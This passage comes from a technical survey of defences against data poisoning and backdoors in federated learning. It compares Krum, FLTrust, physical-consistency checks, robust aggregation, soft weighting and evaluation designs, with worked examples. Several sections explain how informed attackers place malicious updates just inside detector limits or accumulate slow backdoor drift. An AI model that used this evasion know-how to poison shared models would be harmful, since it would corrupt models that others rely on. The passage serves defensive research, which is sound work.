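| Krum | 0% | 9.2 | 14.6 (free riders), 14.7 (min-max) |
| FLTrust | 8% to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 | at most 1.5 |

Krum's loss under data poisoning came from basing the model on a single client's update. It accepted none of the attackers' updates. The best rule, *FLTrust* (2020), compares each client's update with one the server computes by training on a small clean dataset, rather than with the majority. The more closely the two updates point in the same direction, the more weight the client gets.

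These figures come from three runs per setting, and the check did worse in other tests. Over 20 runs, it admitted 3 of 60 batches containing replayed attacks. On a second testbed with fewer useful flow meters, it admitted 23.5% of batches in which the attackers had scaled the flows. It rejected none of the honest clients' data, but the honest clients on each testbed were different periods from a single plant's record, and real plants differ more from one another. The model was also a poor detector even without an attack, flagging only about 20% of the targeted measurements.

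Attackers who knew the physical relations adjusted their sensor readings to satisfy them, and 63% of the adjusted batches passed. The adjustment itself weakened the attack, removing 55% of the damage on average across five aggregation rules. Excluding the batches that still failed raised the share of damage removed to 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). Nijsse and colleagues obtained that result with nine relations, having relaxed their selection criteria after an initial five missed a ten-hour attack. With the initial five, excluding batches brought no significant benefit beyond the adjustment.

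The most serious weakness is that nothing ensures a client trains its update on the data the server checked. A client that controls its own software can submit honest data for the check and train on something else. The check therefore protects against a plant whose records someone has corrupted, but the aggregation rule is the only defence against a plant that deliberately cheats. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open how well attackers would do if they adapted to the check and the aggregation rule at once.

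### What each second stage needs

| Second stage | What the server needs | What can still get through or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation rule | An honest majority among accepted clients; for some rules, the number of attackers | Malicious updates close to honest ones |
| Fine-tuning | Clean examples that resemble the clients' data | Backdoors that move the model far or resist retraining |
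| Comparison with a trusted update | Clean data at the server and access to each update | Poor results if the server's data is unrepresentative |
| Physical check | A clean operating record, enough sensors and proofs from clients | Poisoning outside the data it checks |
| Recovery from stored updates | A record of past training and clients that will recompute some updates | Attackers the detector never identifies |

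Fine-tuning needs only the combined model, so a server that uses secure aggregation can still do it. The tests do not measure this practical advantage. Fenaux and colleagues note that clients can also prove in zero knowledge that their updates are within a length limit. Norm clipping with fine-tuning could therefore work with secure aggregation, unlike most detectors, although four attackers in 20 were enough to break it.

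When both stages share a clean dataset, they can fail for the same reason, which a second stage should avoid. If the server uses the same examples to judge updates and to fine-tune the model, a missing class or a poisoned example affects both stages. Drawing the two datasets from different sources would reduce this risk but require finding more clean data.

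## Whether layered defences fail gradually or abruptly

A defence fails gracefully if a slightly stronger attack does only slightly more damage, so a plot of damage against attack strength has no sudden jump. Attack strength can mean the share of malicious clients, the detector's miss rate, or how much the attacker knows. Knowledge comes in steps, so failure there is abrupt if one extra fact, such as the detector's threshold, takes the attacker from almost no success to almost complete success. The shape of the curve matters because operators rarely know the strength of the attack they face, and where the curve is steep, underestimating the attack slightly means much more damage than expected.

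### Damage curves and averages

In statistics, the maxbias curve plots the largest error that contaminated data can cause against the contaminated fraction (*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, 2008). The breakdown point is the fraction at which this error becomes infinite, so it does not show how the error grows at smaller fractions. A high breakdown point also does not make an estimator good. *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) gives the example of an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero, which has a breakdown point of one but is useless. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) generalises the concept to the fraction at which the error passes a level the operator chooses.

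A low average accuracy loss doesn't show that a defence fails gradually. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) redesigns FLAegis so that outsiders can check the server's work, and reports an average accuracy loss below 4% across the settings tested. An average loss of 4 points over 20 settings could mean 4 points in each, or 80 points in one and none in the others (own arithmetic). The paper also reports that no tested setting failed catastrophically, which is better evidence of gradual failure than the average, though it doesn't show how close any setting came to collapse.

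### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each honest client sends one number from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The detector excludes everything beyond ±2, which removes about 4.6% of honest clients. The attackers know this limit and send values just below 2. The example assumes enough clients that random variation can be ignored. Its figures were calculated for this report.

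If β is the malicious fraction and Φ(m) is the share of honest values below m, half of all values lie below the median when (1 − β)Φ(m) = ½. The attackers therefore shift the median from 0 to

m = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − β))).

The detector doesn't change this result, because it removes equal numbers of honest values from both ends. The average of the accepted values shifts to about 2β/(β + 0.954(1 − β)).

| Malicious clients | Median alone | Detector + median | Detector + average |
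|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 45% | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.92 |
| 50% | no limit | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| 60% | no limit | 2.00 | 1.22 |

The median gives a lower error than the average until about 34% of clients are malicious, and a higher error after that. Which rule an operator should prefer depends on how much error is tolerable. Error reaches 0.5 at 28% malicious clients with the median and 24% with the average, but it reaches 1 at 41% with the median and 49% with the average. Error also rises more gradually with the average, almost in a straight line, while with the median it rises more and more steeply.

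Against these attackers, adding the detector to the median doesn't help until 48.8% of clients are malicious, when the median reaches 2. It does help against attackers who don't know the limit and send 1,000, because it excludes them all. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) found a similar pattern when it moved a cluster of outliers around a regression line. The robust methods made appreciable errors only when the outliers were at an intermediate distance.

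The second stage matters more when the detector's mistakes don't depend on the values sent. Suppose 40% of clients are malicious and the detector misses a share q of them but excludes no honest clients. The median then shifts by 0.21 at q = 25%, 0.43 at 50%, 0.67 at 75% and 0.97 at 100%. With a plain average of 30 honest clients and one missed attacker who sends 1,000, the result shifts by 32. The robust rule therefore makes the damage rise gradually with the miss rate in this case, and the worst-case bound for the trimmed mean also rose gradually.

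### Where the cap on damage comes from

The limit of ±2 caps the damage even when most clients are malicious, because it doesn't depend on what the clients send. An estimator is translation equivariant if adding the same number to every input adds that number to the result. *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* cites a proof that no translation equivariant estimator of an average can have a breakdown point above one half, apart from rounding in small samples. A fixed limit isn't translation equivariant, so the proof doesn't apply to it. But if training moves the honest average from 0 to 3, the detector excludes 84% of honest clients (own arithmetic). The server therefore needs trusted data, or some other outside reference, to keep the limit in the right place.

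Most of the detectors described earlier take their reference from the clients instead. Suppose the detector accepts values within 2 of the median of all clients, and the server averages the accepted values. Attackers shift the median, which moves the limit, and send values just inside it. With 40% malicious clients, the result is off by 1.46, compared with 0.82 under the fixed limit. The error rises to 3.0 with 49% and is unbounded once attackers have a majority (own arithmetic).

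### How one decision can cause a jump

Exclusion is all or nothing, so a tiny change in an update can have a much larger effect on the result. Gillespie proves this for MultiKrum in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026). If two updates are tied for the last place in the selection, an arbitrarily small change can swap them. When the two are a distance Δ apart and the server averages m updates, the swap moves the result by Δ/m, which is 0.2 in Gillespie's example (m = 5, Δ = 1).

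With 1,000 accepted clients, the same swap would move the result by only 0.001, so single flips matter mainly in small federations. However, attackers who send the same update are accepted or excluded together. If 10 of 50 clients send 2 and the honest average is 0, the result is 0 with a limit just below 2 and 0.4 with a limit just above it. A detector that keeps the larger of two clusters can fail even more abruptly. If it separates attackers from honest clients perfectly, it excludes every attacker when 24 of 50 clients are attackers, but keeps only the attackers when there are 26 (own arithmetic).

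Averaging over many rounds can hide these jumps. If the ten attackers get through in 5% of rounds at one setting, 50% at the next and 95% at a third, the average shift rises from 0.02 to 0.20 to 0.38, although the shift in each round is either 0 or 0.4 (own arithmetic). Some detectors' averages also jump, as SignGuard's did under the LIE attack in the tests by Mármol Campos and colleagues.

The server's decision about one client can also change because another client changes its update. One version of the detector by Lesaignoux and colleagues excludes clients whose similarity to the average model is below the mean for all clients. Suppose eight honest clients have a similarity of 0.98 and an attacker has 0.90. The mean is 0.97, so the server excludes the attacker. If a second attacker joins with a similarity of −1, and the other similarities stay the same, the mean falls to 0.77 and the server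 accepts the first attacker (own arithmetic).

### Giving suspects less weight

Statisticians have long been able to give outliers less weight instead of excluding them. The Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee (1989) recommended this in *Robust Statistics* to chemists who were used to discarding odd measurements.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the server gives full weight to values within 1 of zero and reduces the weight steadily to zero at a distance of 3. Attackers now lose weight as they move outwards, so with 20% of the clients their best position is about 1.65, which shifts the result by 0.26. With 40% they can shift it by 0.55. A hard limit at ±1.73, which keeps the same total weight of honest clients, allows shifts of 0.37 and 0.73 (own arithmetic). In this example, gradual weighting reduces the shift at both malicious shares, and a small change in one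 update no longer makes the result jump.

Published systems are less gradual than this. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, score each client's reputation R on consistency with its past updates, distance from other clients' updates, and reliability of participation. A client at or above a threshold Θ has a weight of 1, and one between Θ/2 and Θ has a weight of R/Θ. Below Θ/2 the server excludes it, so its weight drops from a half to zero in one step. The threshold moves as well:

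Θ = base level + γ × convergence − δ × share of suspicious updates.

If δ is positive, a heavier attack lowers the threshold and makes the server more lenient, which could turn a gradual decline into a steep one. Younesi and colleagues report that FLARE maintained its performance when 5% to 30% of clients were malicious.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P, 2026) presents FL-LTD, which never excludes a client. Each client reports its training loss, and the server flags clients whose loss jumps or stops changing while it is still high. A flagged client gets a fixed low weight for several rounds, then returns to full weight if it causes no new alarm. Its weight still drops suddenly, but by less than if it were excluded. With five clients and a low weight of 0.1, a flagged client's share of the average falls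 from 20% to 2.4%. An attacker can cancel this reduction by making its update 8.2 times as long, unless the server also clips updates (own arithmetic).

In a 20-round test with five clients, one of them malicious, FL-LTD reached 84% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 41% for plain averaging. The malicious client altered its reported loss. Plain averaging doesn't use the reported loss, so the client presumably sent harmful updates too. An attacker who sent the same updates but reported a believable loss might escape detection. The test had no version that excluded flagged clients, so it doesn't show whether reducing their weight works better than excluding them.

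*SecureFed* (2025) compares its full system, which weights clients by a trust score, with a version that only accepts or excludes them. The full system reached 92.5% accuracy and the other version reached 89.3%. This suggests that weighting can help, but a comparison at one setting can't show whether either version fails gradually or abruptly.

Soft weights can also rise steeply. Lesaignoux and colleagues propose an optional weight of 1/(1 − similarity) for accepted clients, which gives 10 at a similarity of 0.90 and 100 at 0.99 (own arithmetic). Since models that share the same old parameters tend to be very similar, small differences between clients could determine which one dominates the average.

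### Switching between rules

A server could also keep several rules and use whichever works best in each round. In the one-dimensional example, it would always get the lower of the two errors by using the median when fewer than 34% of clients are malicious and the average of accepted values when more are. At 50%, the error would be 1.02 instead of 2 (own arithmetic). But the server doesn't know the malicious share, so it needs another way to choose.

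In one defence by Yue and colleagues, the server tests the result of every aggregation rule on 100 reference examples and adopts the one with the lowest loss. Their other defence, described earlier, clusters the outputs of several rules and needs no reference data. They plot the change in accuracy against the share of malicious clients for both defences and for the individual rules. Both defences avoided severe drops in accuracy, even when attackers switched tactics between rounds.

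The curves also show that more attackers don't always do more damage. FreqFed failed against one attack when 10% of clients were malicious, but its average results held up well from 20% to 50%. Yue and colleagues explain that when there are few attackers, FreqFed's clustering method uses a looser definition of a cluster and then groups them with honest clients.

They also designed an attack to defeat the combined defences. The attackers look for a poorly performing model close to the honest one and aim their updates at it. When the server used the reference set to choose rules and 30% to 50% of clients were malicious, this attack reduced accuracy by 5 to 15 points more than the other attacks did. Larger reference sets generally reduced the damage.

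### Damage that builds up and recovery afterwards

A small error in each round can become a large one over time, or it can level off. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, prove a bound that covers both the accumulation and the recovery. It applies to strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and so have a single best model:

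distance from the best model after T rounds ≤ (1 − λ/(L + λ))ᵀ × starting distance + 2Δ/λ.

Here λ and L are lower and upper limits on how sharply the loss curves, and Δ combines the error caused by attackers with ordinary sampling error. The first term shrinks every round and the second stays, so the damage from a steady attack levels off. For their filtering rule, the attackers' part of Δ grows in proportion to √ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the malicious share. It is eight times larger at 40% than at 10% (own arithmetic), and it rises steeply but without a jump below 50%.

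If the attack stops, training continues from the poisoned model, and Δ contains only sampling error. With λ/(L + λ) = 0.1, about 12% of the damage remains after 20 rounds without an attack (own arithmetic). Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, so for them the theorem guarantees only that training reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. The model at that point may be worse than the one training would have found without the attack.

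A defence against backdoors can fail abruptly even when the model shifts gradually. Suppose a backdoor works only once the accumulated shift exceeds 1, and honest training removes 2% of the shift per round. If attackers add 0.019 per round, the shift levels off at 0.95 and the backdoor never works, but if they add 0.021, it works after about 150 rounds. Recovery is also slow. If the shift has reached 2.5 when the attack stops, the backdoor keeps working for another 45 rounds, compared with about 4 if honest training removed 20% per round (own arithmetic). FLARE's tests include a cumulative attack like this, in which attackers imitate honest updates and add a small, persistent drift that is hard to see in any single round.

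A detector's memory also affects what happens after an attack. FLARE lowers a client's reputation faster than it restores it, so returning attackers regain trust slowly, but so do honest clients that the server wrongly suspected.

### A test that would answer the question

To find out whether layering makes failure more gradual, researchers would need to test the same attacker against the detector with plain averaging, the robust rule alone, and the pipeline that combines them. The attacker should know the defence and the honest updates, and should redesign its attack for each defence, because a fixed attack would favour defences it wasn't designed for. In tests reported in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing* (2025), an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error on clothing images from 21% to 90% but left the error of plain averaging at 19%.

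The three defences should also be equally accurate when nobody attacks. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, argued that rules for rejecting outliers are best seen as insurance policies. The premium here is the accuracy lost without an attack, and comparing two policies makes sense only if their premiums are similar. In the same clothing test, error without an attack was 19% for plain averaging, 21% for Krum, and 23% for the median and the trimmed mean. Researchers could match the defences by adjusting the detector's limit or the number of values the rule trims.

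Each defence then needs testing across the full range of attacker numbers, from one to just over half the clients. A second set of runs would replace some of the detector's verdicts with deliberate errors, to vary the miss rate directly. A third would vary what the attacker knows. The runs should also continue after the attack stops, and the results should include individual rounds as well as averages.

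Each point on the curve needs several runs with different clients as attackers. In *FedSV* (2025), one strategy did worse with 20% malicious clients than with 40%, because the attackers in the 20% case happened to hold half the examples of three classes. Testing 1 to 11 attackers among 20 clients, with three defences, four levels of knowledge and five repeats, takes 660 training runs (own arithmetic), which is feasible for small models.

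Layering would make failure more gradual if the largest jump in the pipeline's curve were smaller than the largest jump in either single-stage curve, but a lower average alone would not be enough.

*ByzFL* (2025) provides some of the software needed. It lets researchers chain a preparatory step, such as clipping or nearest-neighbour mixing, with a robust rule. Researchers would have to add detectors, and also stronger attackers, because the included attacks automatically adjust only one number, the attack's strength.

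None of the studies discussed here meets all these conditions. Yue and colleagues come closest to full curves, with 30 clients and an attack built for their own defence, but they don't separate a detector from the aggregation rule that follows it. The FLAegis tests separate the two stages at five shares of malicious clients, but the attackers know neither the rule nor the honest updates. Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg against informed attackers only at shares of 10% and 60%, so they could not distinguish a jump between those shares from a gradual change. Fenaux and colleagues used a fully informed attacker but did not test FLAME's detector without its clipping and noise.
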